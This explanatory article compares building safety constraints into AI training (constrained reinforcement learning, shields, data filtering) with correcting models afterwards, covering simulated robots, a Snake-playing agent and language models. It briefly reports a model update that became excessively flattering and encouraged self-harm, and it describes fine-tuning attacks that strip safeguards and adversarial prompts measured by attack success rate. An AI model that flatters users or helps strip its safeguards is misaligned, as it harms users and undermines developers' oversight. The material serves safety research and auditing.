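# Building safety constraints into AI training versus correcting models afterwards

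## What it means to build a constraint in or to correct afterwards

A safety constraint limits what an AI system may do or know, whatever its task. Developers build a constraint in by shaping the data the system learns from or the objective it is trained to meet. They correct a system afterwards when it already has the behaviour or knowledge in question, and they then alter it or put controls around it. Researchers have tried both approaches on simulated robots, game-playing programs and language models. The choice affects how easily a safeguard breaks, what resources it requires, whether it lasts through further training, and whether anyone besides the developer can confirm that it works.

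### One rule, five places to put it

Take a delivery robot in a warehouse that must stay out of a marked area of the floor.

If the robot learns by imitating recorded routes, its engineers can put the rule into the training data by deleting every recording that crosses the area. The robot then has no example of crossing to copy, but it may still cross the area if it has learned a general habit of taking the shortest path.

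If the robot learns by trial and error instead (reinforcement learning), the engineers can put the rule into the training objective. The robot's policy gives the probability of each possible move in every situation. After each move the robot receives a numerical reward, say a point per parcel delivered, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total. The engineers add a second number, a cost, which counts every step inside the area. They then look for the policy that maximises J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where J is the expected total reward of policy π, J_c its expected total cost and d the limit. A common method uses a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost that rises for as long as the robot breaks the limit. Because the limit applies to the expected cost, a robot that strays into the area now and then can still meet it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*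 (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with rules that must hold at every step, which are harder to learn and which engineers often enforce with an outside mechanism.

The other three places apply to a robot that already drives through the area. Engineers can fine-tune the robot, which means training it further, in this case on routes that go round the area. They can also repair it by directly changing its weights so that a stated property holds afterwards, such as "no move into the area from any neighbouring square". Weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network, and training stores the policy in them. Or engineers can leave the policy alone and put a shield, also called a safety filter, between it and the wheels to check each move against a map and block the forbidden ones. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic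 Shields* (2018), a shield guides an agent to satisfy the safety objective "as long as the shield is used".

If somebody moves the tape on the floor, the shield needs a new map, the fine-tuned robot needs more fine-tuning, and the repaired robot needs a new repair. The robots that learned the rule from their data or their objective need to repeat at least some of their training. If a thief takes the shielded robot and removes the shield, it drives straight through the area, while the others probably still go round it.

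### How a language model is made

Developers can constrain a language model at the same five points, spread over a longer production process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, lists the stages in order, though in practice they overlap.

Developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet and filter out duplicates and some harmful material. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model then learns to predict text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but doesn't reliably answer questions or decline to answer them.

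Post-training gives the model those habits. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, where the reward comes from human ratings of the model's answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. The terms from the robot example still apply, but the policy is now the rule that picks the next piece of text given the text so far, and the reward is a score for the answer.

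Next, developers combine the model with other components, such as a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs, into a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system built around several models. At deployment, the company either runs the model on servers it controls and gives people access, or publishes the weights. A model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify is called an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Developers later update the model, often through more fine-tuning, because this avoids repeating all of pretraining.

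A released model usually has constraints from several of these stages. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes filtering personal and harmful content out of the training data, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in line with the company's policies.

### When the constraint enters and where it sits

Talk of "building safety in" tends to run two questions together. One is how early the constraint enters. The other is whether it sits inside the learned system, in the weights, or outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts safeguards mainly by the answer to the question of place. It puts data curation and unlearning (changing a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen body of knowledge) under one heading, as safeguards "baked into the model parameters". Yet curation acts before the model has learned the material and unlearning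 acts after. Keeping the two questions apart gives four combinations:

| | Inside the learned system | Outside the learned system |
|---|---|---|
| While the behaviour or knowledge forms | Deleting recorded routes; a cost on entering the area; filtering pretraining text | A shield that blocks moves during training |
| Once it exists | Fine-tuning on new routes; repair; refusal training; unlearning | A shield fitted to the finished robot; a filter on a chatbot's answers |

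Two Anthropic releases show how much safety can depend on safeguards outside a model's weights. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners who defend critical software and released Fable 5 to the general public with additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Testing only one of them would reveal rather little about how safe the other is to release.

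The top right cell of the table contains outside components that act during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes filters that engineers use both during and after training. A filter that runs during training changes the experience the policy learns from, so its timing puts it with the built-in constraints. It is still a separate part that someone can remove later, and a robot that never entered the marked area during training may not have learned to avoid it.

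Other methods are hard to classify because "early" has no sharp boundary. Many developers now include a phase called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes midtraining on synthetic documents meant to instil particular beliefs about values. Such training could count as either built in or added later, because it comes after the model has learned most of what it knows but before it has learned most of its behaviour as an assistant. Safety interventions can also start earlier or later within pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues,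 2026) tests starting points 0%, 20% and 60% of the way through the training text.

Constrained fine-tuning is the hardest case to classify. A developer takes a pretrained model and trains it to be as helpful as possible while keeping a measure of harm under a limit. The limit is part of the training objective, as in the robot example, but it is added only after pretraining.

Whether a constraint counts as built in depends on which behaviour or knowledge is meant. The habit of giving helpful answers forms during this fine-tuning, with the limit in place, so the constraint is built in for that habit. But the model learned whatever it knows about explosives in pretraining, so for that knowledge the constraint is an after-the-fact correction. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim supplement to the 2025 edition of the international report, makes the same distinction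 when it separates stopping a model from developing a harmful capability from training a model that may have that capability to resist misuse.

### Four tests for a safeguard

**Brittleness** is how easily a safeguard fails on inputs or conditions it was not prepared for, with the weights unchanged. For the robot, one could rearrange the shelves and count how many runs end up in the marked area. For language models, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which the model complies. This rate depends heavily on the attacker's methods and number of attempts. Sam and colleagues use plain harmful requests and a harder set with adversarial text tailored to each model. Some developers report success within ten attempts, a measure that Bengio and colleagues reproduce for attacks through manipulated inputs. A model can have a low attack success rate on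 a single attempt and a high one within ten, so two rates are comparable only if the tests match.

**Capability cost** is the loss of wanted ability, or the extra computation, that a safeguard causes. Researchers measure lost ability by running standard tests of general knowledge, common sense and mathematics on models with and without the safeguard. They also measure over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. Anthropic therefore reports both the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and the rate of over-refusal for its model Claude Opus 5. Sam and colleagues use another language model to sort answers to harmless requests into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and count both kinds of refusal as failures.

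The computation required can also be substantial. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which presents models that judge content against a written policy, reports that in some launches the company devoted up to 16% of total computation to this kind of safety reasoning.

**Reversal under fine-tuning** is the loss of a safeguard when somebody trains the model further, by accident or on purpose. Researchers test for it by running safety tests before and after fine-tuning. To test for accidental loss, Sam and colleagues fine-tune their models on one pass through a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. To test for deliberate removal, researchers fine-tune on harmful material and record how much training the safeguard withstands, often in steps, each of which is one update of the weights.

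Step counts are less precise than they look. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses them to compare attacks across studies, but warns that the models, the data, the amount of text per step and the training settings all vary. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", with studies differing in their attacks, metrics and assumptions about the attacker. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make this burdensome. The test therefore has no passing score and is best read as a measure of how much effort an attack takes.

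**Auditability** is how far someone other than the developer can check that a safeguard exists and works. It has no standard numerical measure, but it can be described by what an outsider would need to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) provides terms for this access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access adds some view of the internals, such as the model's intermediate reasoning. White-box access covers the weights, the architecture and the training data. The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rise as the auditor relies less on the company's word, and describes the top two as not yet feasible.

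The evidence needed to check a safeguard depends on the type of safeguard. An outsider can test a filter on a chatbot's answers by using the product, but needs a version without the filter to see how the underlying model behaves. To confirm that a developer removed certain documents before pretraining, the outsider needs records of the training data, and most open-weight releases don't include that data. Findings also go out of date, and Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire when the system changes in a way that invalidates the audit's assumptions, which can happen within days.

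### The opening argument on each side

One argument for building constraints in early is that it leaves less to undo. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is difficult to remove later. An attacker only has to defeat the refusals of a model that has dangerous knowledge, but has to find that knowledge and teach it to a model that never learned it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) applies similar reasoning to values: training appears to be path-dependent, meaning that what a model learns first can have lasting effects, so values present from the start may persist better than values added at the end. This is a reason to expect early values to last, but it doesn't yet show that they do. Sam and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that safety material introduced too early could damage a model's abilities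 or restrict it before it has learned the basic structure of language.

Developers also have to foresee a danger before they can filter it out of the training data. Casper and colleagues point out that a mistake in choosing the data may not show until the end of a long training run, and fixing it may then mean training again from scratch. Later measures can respond to harms that nobody foresaw, and some are easy to change. OpenAI's safeguard models take the policy as input each time they are used, so a developer can rewrite the rules without retraining anything, and OpenAI recommends them for harms that are still emerging. A company that runs its own model can also withdraw it. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version.

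Correcting a model afterwards depends on who holds the weights. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can publish a correction but can't make anyone install it, and users can run the model without the accompanying filter.

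## Training simulated robots under a cost limit

The warehouse robot's limit on steps inside the marked area is a constraint built into the training objective. Researchers have tested such limits mostly on simulated robots, which can hit obstacles thousands of times without breaking anything. Training under a limit often brings the average cost down to near the limit. But a robot can exceed the limit earlier in training, and individual runs can exceed it even when the average does not.

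### From a limit to a price

Researchers call the warehouse engineers' problem, to maximise J(π) while J_c(π) stays at or below d, a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward R and a cost C for each step, and the limit d. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, define the two totals like this:

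J(π) = E[Σ γ^t R_t]

J_c(π) = E[Σ γ^t C_t]

E is the average over the runs that policy π produces, t is the step number, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later steps count for less.

A neural network learns by climbing towards a higher score, so engineers fold the limit into the score. They write the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

and look for the policy that does best when an imaginary opponent sets the multiplier λ as unfavourably as possible. Against a policy within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the plain reward. Against a policy over the limit, the opponent can raise λ without end and push L towards minus infinity. The winner is therefore the best policy within the limit, which is the original problem again.

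Training alternates two updates. One moves the policy's weights θ towards more reward and less cost, and the other moves the multiplier:

θ ← θ + η(∇J − λ∇J_c)

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_c − d))

Here η and K are step sizes, and ∇ marks the direction in which a total rises fastest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation". Safe RLHF, a method for training language models under a limit on harm, uses the same idea.

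Engineers still have to choose K and the starting penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) by hand. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page from the manual of a widely used software library, warns that setting either one high may leave the robot with little reward, while setting it low may let the robot break the cost limit.

### A fast route and a slow one

For example, a robot might have two routes to its goal. The fast route gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, the slow route gives a reward of 6 and no cost, and the average cost can be at most 0.25. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its average reward is 6 + 4p and its average cost is p. Its best policy is to take the fast route a quarter of the time, for an average reward of 7.

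The Lagrangian is 6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.25), which rearranges to 6 + 0.25λ + (4 − λ)p. The robot gains from more fast trips when λ is below 4 and loses from them when λ is above 4. The two routes are worth the same only when λ is exactly 4, since 10 − 4 = 6, so only then can a mixture be a best choice. This λ is also the rate at which the robot's reward rises as the limit d is loosened, so raising d by 0.1 would let the robot earn 0.4 more.

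Suppose a learner starts at a price of 0, with K = 1, and always picks the route that is better at the current price, or the slow one if they tie. It takes the fast route for six rounds, at four times the permitted cost, while the price rises by 0.75 a round to 4.5. It then takes the slow route for three rounds, and the price falls by 0.25 a round to 3.75. One fast round brings the price back to 4.5, and the cycle of three slow rounds and one fast round repeats forever.

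Over a whole cycle the learner takes the fast route exactly a quarter of the time, as it should. But at any given moment its policy is to take that route either always or never, so the robot is left with the wrong policy whenever training stops. A smaller K shrinks the swings in the penalty but not in the robot's behaviour, and it lengthens the high-cost first phase.

The penalty multiplier can switch as abruptly as the policy. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that for a fixed policy, the exact best multiplier is zero while the cost is under the limit and jumps to its highest allowed value once the cost exceeds it.

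A neural network's policy changes gradually, so in real training the cost tends to rise and fall in waves instead of jumping. The penalty weight keeps rising while the cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The high weight then pushes the cost well below the limit, the weight falls, and the cost climbs again. Stooke and colleagues recorded this lag of a quarter of a cycle on a simulated four-legged robot called Doggo. They recognised it from control engineering, where a controller that only adds up past errors (integral control) is known for reacting late. Some of the lag is deliberate, because proofs that the method converges rely on the weight changing more slowly than the policy.

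### What a limit on the average allows

Even the ideal policy in the example exceeds a cost of 0.25 in a quarter of its runs. Each fast trip costs 1, and the slow trips bring the average down to 0.25. In general, if costs can't be negative, a limit of d on the average guarantees only that at most one run in k costs k times d or more. The example reaches that bound, since one run in four costs four times the limit. A limit of 0.25 on every run would give a stronger guarantee, but it would rule out the fast route and reduce the reward from 7 to 6.

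Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the example of landing a plane, where a 0.99 probability of success may not be enough. They also show that the problem can arise without any randomness in the physics. In a simulated balancing task of this kind, agents with a limit on their average cost learned to prioritize safety from some starting positions and performance from others. Their average cost was within the limit, so the average alone would not have revealed the difference.

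### Damping the swings

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to keep the policy near the limit at every step of training. It extends trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a learning algorithm that changes the policy only slightly at each step. A mathematical bound relates the expected returns of two policies that are close together, so CPO can use data from the current policy to predict the cost of the next. It searches for a nearby policy with more reward and a predicted cost within the limit, and takes a smaller step if the first attempt fails its checks. In the two-route example, CPO would gradually raise the share of fast trips and stop at about a quarter.

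Stooke and colleagues write that constrained policy optimization (CPO) guarantees that each iteration nearly satisfies the constraint, but that its search for an acceptable step is time-consuming. CPO limits the average cost across runs, so it protects individual runs no better than a Lagrange multiplier does. It also did no better than simple Lagrangian methods in the first comparison on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019.

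Safety Gym became the usual test environment for these methods. A robot moves towards a goal in an open arena, and a new goal appears each time it arrives, until 1,000 steps have passed. The robot can be anything from the simple Point to the 12-jointed Doggo. Hazards are placed at random, often in its way. Touching one adds to the cost but doesn't necessarily slow the robot down, so a robot that ignores hazards can collect rewards faster than one that avoids them. The robot senses its surroundings only through a coarse simulated lidar.

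Stooke and colleagues' own remedy is to keep the multiplier but calculate it like the control signal in a thermostat or a cruise control. Their PID rule (proportional, integral, derivative) is

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

Δ is the current excess of cost over the limit, so the first term responds immediately. I is the running sum of past excesses, held at zero or above, and using this term alone gives the ordinary Lagrangian method. ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell, so it can raise the penalty before the cost reaches the limit.

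With the ordinary rule, the cost swung or overshot its limit in most Safety Gym tasks. Raising K_I alone steadied the cost but reduced the reward, because the penalty weight jumped between extremes. Adding the proportional term removed most of the swings and kept the reward high over a wide range of settings. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the example shown.

It is less clear how far this carries over to other tasks. Sootla and colleagues tuned a PID agent at length on their own tasks and found that it performed much like the ordinary Lagrangian one. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) stress that Lagrangian methods depend crucially on the choice of multiplier. Engineers still use PID control, however. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for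 Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), for example, applies it to a policy for emergency manoeuvres.

### Giving each run a budget

Sauté RL keeps the learning algorithm unchanged and modifies the robot's observations and reward. Each run starts with a safety budget equal to d. Every cost reduces the budget, and the policy receives the remaining fraction as an input alongside the sensor readings. The robot receives its normal reward while some budget is left, but once it overspends the budget, a fixed penalty replaces the reward at every step. With an infinite penalty, the best policy would stay within the budget with probability one, provided that any policy can. In practice, Sootla and colleagues use a finite penalty, which only approximates this guarantee.

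Because the budget is an input, an operator can change the limit later without retraining. On the balancing task, agents trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets, apart from a few runs that went over the limit. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to the limit more reliably.

The Car Goal comparison shows how different the two kinds of limit can be. A simulated car has to reach a goal near an unsafe region, and each time step it spends there adds to the cost. All four agents in the table use TRPO.

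| Agent | Task return (mean ± standard deviation) | Mean cost | 90th percentile of cost | 99th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2.96 ± 0.46 | 19.88 | 52.00 | 68.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.91 ± 0.47 | 16.65 | 51.00 | 64.07 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 2.91 ± 0.61 | 13.72 | 48.00 | 83.00 |
| Sauté | 2.81 ± 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The cost limit was about 20. Sootla and colleagues set it at the average cost of the unconstrained agent, and they report a limit of 20 for the same task with the Point robot. The unconstrained car, with an average cost of 19.88, already met the limit, so the two Lagrangian agents had little pressure to improve. One in ten of their runs still had a cost of around 50, and the worst PID runs were worse than the worst unconstrained ones. This is good evidence that a limit on average cost can fail to reduce the cost of the worst runs. It is weaker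 evidence against Lagrangian training itself, since an engineer who cared about those runs could have set a much lower limit.

Sauté's return was about 5% lower, a difference well within the spread between runs. At least 99% of its runs had no cost. But the mean cost was 0.22, so the few remaining runs must have averaged at least about 22, slightly over the limit. The theory guarantees safety "with probability one" for an ideal policy, and the trained car came close to that.

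The comparison comes from the paper that introduced Sauté. The paper tuned Sauté for this task and also tuned the PID agent, but left the unconstrained, Lagrangian and CPO agents on default settings. It used a simplified version of Safety Gym with the unsafe region in a fixed place, and took its figures from training data instead of separate tests of finished policies.

Results from elsewhere are mixed. Yu and colleagues reproduce archived runs of older methods on HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent sees the world through first-person images. Sauté's average cost exceeded the budget in 11 of 18 settings, reaching 424 against a budget of 50 in one of them. PID-Lagrangian agents went over budget in nine settings, but never by more than 5%. Sauté stayed within budget on each of five simpler tasks with speed limits. Evidently, an agent that has trouble learning the task from images can far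 exceed its per-run budget, whatever the theoretical results for the ideal policy.

### Newer controllers, and a price for every state

Sootla and colleagues note that Sauté does not address violations during training, which matter a great deal if the robot is real. Several methods from 2026 try to reduce these violations by replacing the rule that sets the penalty for them.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) borrows active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) from engineering. The controller sets a moving target that starts at the robot's current cost and curves down smoothly to the final limit, d. This allows some excess cost early on but leads to fewer violent corrections. A second component estimates how far the cost is drifting because of noise and changes in the policy, and adjusts the penalty on cost to cancel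 the drift. PID control is a special case of this rule.

In one task, a simulated racing car learned to drive to a goal under a cost limit of 25, using a common learning algorithm called PPO. The share of training episodes over the limit was 81% with the ordinary multiplier, 72% with PID and 47% with ADRC, and the average costs were 54, 49 and 30 respectively. ADRC was a real improvement, but almost half of its episodes still broke the limit, and so did its average cost over training. Results varied widely between repetitions.

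The effect on reward depended on the task. On a one-legged hopping robot trained with TRPO, switching from PID to ADRC cut violations from 39% of episodes to under 1% but lowered the reward by a quarter. On a swimming robot, the same switch reduced violations and raised the reward. Zhang and colleagues say they don't claim safety in every episode.

Yu and colleagues' method, from November 2026, lets the penalty multiplier rise before the average cost reaches the limit. If every run had the same cost, the multiplier would start to rise at half the limit. On a simulated four-legged robot, the share of training updates with an average cost over the limit fell from 38.7% with the ordinary multiplier to 6.7%, with about 1.5% more graphics processor time. On a two-legged walker, it fell from 41.7% to 13.0%. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026)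 proposes another feedback rule, so the field has not settled on one.

All of these controllers set a single penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) for the whole arena. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single weight makes a robot too cautious in safe places and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. They want the constraint to hold at every state, which requires a separate weight for each. Since a moving robot can be in infinitely many states, they train a second neural network that takes the state as input and returns the weight.

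Earlier multiplier networks fluctuated even more than single multipliers, because a network that raises the multiplier for one state also raises it for nearby states, which may be safe. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and acts immediately, while the multiplier is still adjusting. They also calculate a target multiplier for each state and train the network to match it, instead of nudging the network's weights in the direction of the latest violation.

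The researchers tested the method on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with five repetitions each. It trained more steadily and balanced reward and cost better overall than seven other methods, including PID. But it does not absolutely guarantee safety. The proof assumes that reward is a concave function of the policy and cost is a convex one, which is not generally true with neural networks. In the experiments, the researchers also allowed a small tolerance on the constraint so that the robots wouldn't become too cautious.

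### What an auditor can learn from the training record

The cost limit and the multiplier are used only during training, so an outsider who receives only the finished robot will find neither. An auditor with the developer's training records can learn much more.

The limit and the definition of cost show what the developer asked for, and the multiplier's history gives some idea of whether the request had any effect. If the multiplier stayed at zero, the limit never mattered, perhaps because it was as generous as the one in Car Goal. If the multiplier was still climbing at the end, or stuck at the ceiling that many implementations impose, training probably hadn't brought the cost under control. If it rose and fell in regular waves, the robot's behaviour depends on when training stopped, so the auditor should ask for the cost of the exact version in use. A steady positive multiplier suggests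 that the limit was holding back behaviour that would have earned more reward.

The penalty per unit of cost depends on the scale of the rewards, so its size means little on its own. If the engineers in the two-route example multiplied every reward by ten, the best policy would stay the same but the penalty would go from 4 to 40. Stooke and colleagues saw this effect when they scaled the rewards of one task up and down by a factor of ten. They also tested a correction that balances the influence of reward and cost on each update, which would make penalties from different training runs easier to compare.

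Neither the limit nor the price shows how the cost is spread over runs. The recorded average is 0.25 whether one run in four has a cost of 1 and the rest have none, or every run has a cost of 0.25. To tell these apart, the auditor needs the cost of each run, or at least high percentiles like those for Car Goal. The record also omits any harm that the engineers left out of the cost. In one task that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use, hitting a pillar in the arena adds no cost, so a robot could hit it repeatedly without raising its recorded cost.

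A separate penalty multiplier for every state would give an auditor more information. Zhang, Yang and colleagues map their multipliers. High values cover the obstacles and, as the robot speeds up, spread to the surrounding area where it would need room to brake. On the map from an older multiplier network, nearly everything looks dangerous at high speed. Such maps can reveal a hazard that the training missed, but they show estimates, which the auditor would still have to compare with what the robot does.

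A good record also doesn't show how long the safeguard will last. If someone resumed training in the two-route example with the penalty fixed at zero, the fast route would again be worth 4 more than the slow one, and the learner would go straight back to it.

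## Blocking unsafe actions of a game-playing agent

A shield calculates how dangerous each available move is and blocks the ones above a set level of risk, whatever the agent has learned. In a game with simple rules this can prevent every collision, whereas a limit on average cost lets some runs go badly as long as others make up for them. But an agent trained with a shield may play worse once the shield is removed than an agent trained without one.

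### How to build a shield

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues built a shield for a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by cutting the other snake off so that it crashes. The learning agent steers one snake, choosing a corridor at each crossing, and an already trained agent steers the other.

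The shield is based on the safety rule that the head of the agent's snake must never hit the other snake or its own body. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen, so that a program can check it.

The shield also needs a model of the environment. For Snake, the model includes where both snakes are and how likely the opponent is to take each corridor. It leaves out the rewards because they don't affect collisions.

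A program called a model checker then calculates the risk of each move by working backwards. Let R_n(s) be the lowest achievable probability of a collision within n steps of situation s. It is 1 if the snake has already collided, and 0 if it hasn't and no steps remain. Otherwise

R_n(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R_{n−1}(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that move a leads to situation s′. The risk of one particular move over the next k steps is the same sum for that move alone, with n = k. This assumes that the snake will take the safest route at every later crossing, which is optimistic. Könighofer and colleagues note that a stricter shield could assume the most dangerous route.

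Finally, the shield compares each risk with a threshold. Suppose three corridors have risks of 0.4%, 2% and 30%. A threshold of 1% leaves only the first corridor open, while a threshold of 50% leaves all three open. If the risks were 5%, 20% and 60%, no corridor would pass the 1% test. Because the snake has to move, the shield would then leave the safest corridor open, with its 5% risk. So a snake can still crash if it gets into a position with no safe way out.

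A relative threshold needs no separate fallback because it always allows at least the safest move. For example, it might block every move more than twice as risky as that one.

Earlier shields calculated the risks for every possible situation in advance, which took about six hours for a comparable map and a look-ahead of 10 steps. Könighofer and colleagues calculate the risks during play, while the snake is travelling towards the next crossing. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but the time grows exponentially with the number of steps and can reach minutes for a look-ahead close to 30.

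### A thousand games with and without the shield

The main experiment used an agent whose rewards encouraged risk. It earned 100 points for a win and 10 for an apple, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. To win by cutting off its opponent, an agent has to get dangerously close.

Könighofer and colleagues trained this agent in four ways, for 270,000 steps each. One version had no shield. Another had a plain shield that blocked moves with a risk above 1%. The other two had "informed" shields, with thresholds of 1% and 50%, which also deducted 100 points for each blocked move. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a 1% shield.

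| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Plain shield, 1% | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Informed shield, 1% | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
| Informed shield, 50% | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, the four agents did about equally well, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. They never lost through a collision, only when the opponent finished its apples first.

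When tested without a shield, the agent trained without one won 172 more games than the agent trained with the plain shield. The table covers one trained agent per method, so the exact gaps might change if someone repeated the training. But with a more cautious agent on another map, training without a shield again led to the fewest collisions once the shields were off.

During training, however, all three shielded agents scored higher than the unshielded one. A developer who picked the agent with the best training score and released it without its shield would have made a poor choice.

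An unshielded snake that takes a dangerous corridor sometimes crashes and loses 100 points, which makes it less likely to take one again. A snake behind a plain shield never takes that corridor, so it can't learn from its rewards that the corridor is worse than any other. All three shielded snakes also developed a riskier style of play, concentrating on cutting off the other snake instead of avoiding it and collecting apples.

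Deducting points for blocked moves closed only part of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the timing of the penalty may explain this. An informed shield penalises a move that could lead to a crash several steps later, while an unshielded snake loses points at the crash itself, which makes the link between move and penalty easier to learn. They conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs one after training.

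### Switching the shield off

Engineers may still want to remove a shield, for instance because it is too cautious. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested two ways of removing one on six grid-based tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one task, the agent has to reach an exit before a faster robot catches it, but can see only a short distance unless it stops to scan the grid.

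The observations so far don't show for certain where everything is, so the shield tracks every situation that fits them. It allows a move only if a safe way to the goal would remain in all the situations that could follow.

Some agents had a shield throughout training, some never had one, and others had one for 1,000 episodes before it was removed, either suddenly or gradually. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield acted fell from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation in training runs of 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks.

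| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

While a shield fades out, some unsafe moves get through and bring bad rewards, an experience the shielded snakes lacked. There were few violations during learning partly because the shield was still blocking some moves. The 5 violations after learning are better evidence that the agents had learned to avoid danger themselves.

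Even agents whose shield was removed abruptly had about half as many violations as those that never had one, whereas in Snake the shield-trained agents did worse. One likely reason is that Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after losing the shield, while the Snake agents did not. Another is that rewards in their tasks are rare, so an agent without a shield may hardly learn the task. In a maze full of traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one.

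### When a filter costs nothing in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that blocking an agent's actions need not limit how well it can learn, although engineers often assume it does. If a perfect filter is on during both training and deployment, the agent can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails.

The proof depends on what "perfect" means. A state is safe if some policy could avoid failure forever from there. A car speeding towards a wall with no room left to brake hasn't crashed yet, but its state is already unsafe. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is safe. A perfect filter φ takes the state s and the proposed action a and returns the action to carry out, with two properties:

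- φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
- If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

The theorem also assumes that every training run starts in a safe state, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time.

The best total reward that a safe policy can earn from state s, V(s), satisfies

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where r is the immediate reward and s′ the next state. An agent behind the filter can propose anything, but the filter decides what happens, so its best total reward satisfies

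V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones. The first property excludes unsafe actions, and the second ensures no safe action is missing. The two maximums are therefore equal. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best reward behind the filter is also the best reward of any safe policy. A standard learning algorithm that comes close to the best reward behind the filter therefore comes equally close to the best safe policy, provided the filter stays on.

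If the filter replaces "drive into the marked area" with "turn left", and turning left is the best safe move, both proposals earn the same reward, so training favours neither. A policy that always proposes driving into the area is therefore optimal while the filter is on, even though it would be disastrous if the filter were removed. The theorem is consistent with the Snake results, where all four agents did well with the shield on.

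A perfect filter also keeps the system safe under any policy, including a badly fine-tuned one, for as long as nobody removes it.

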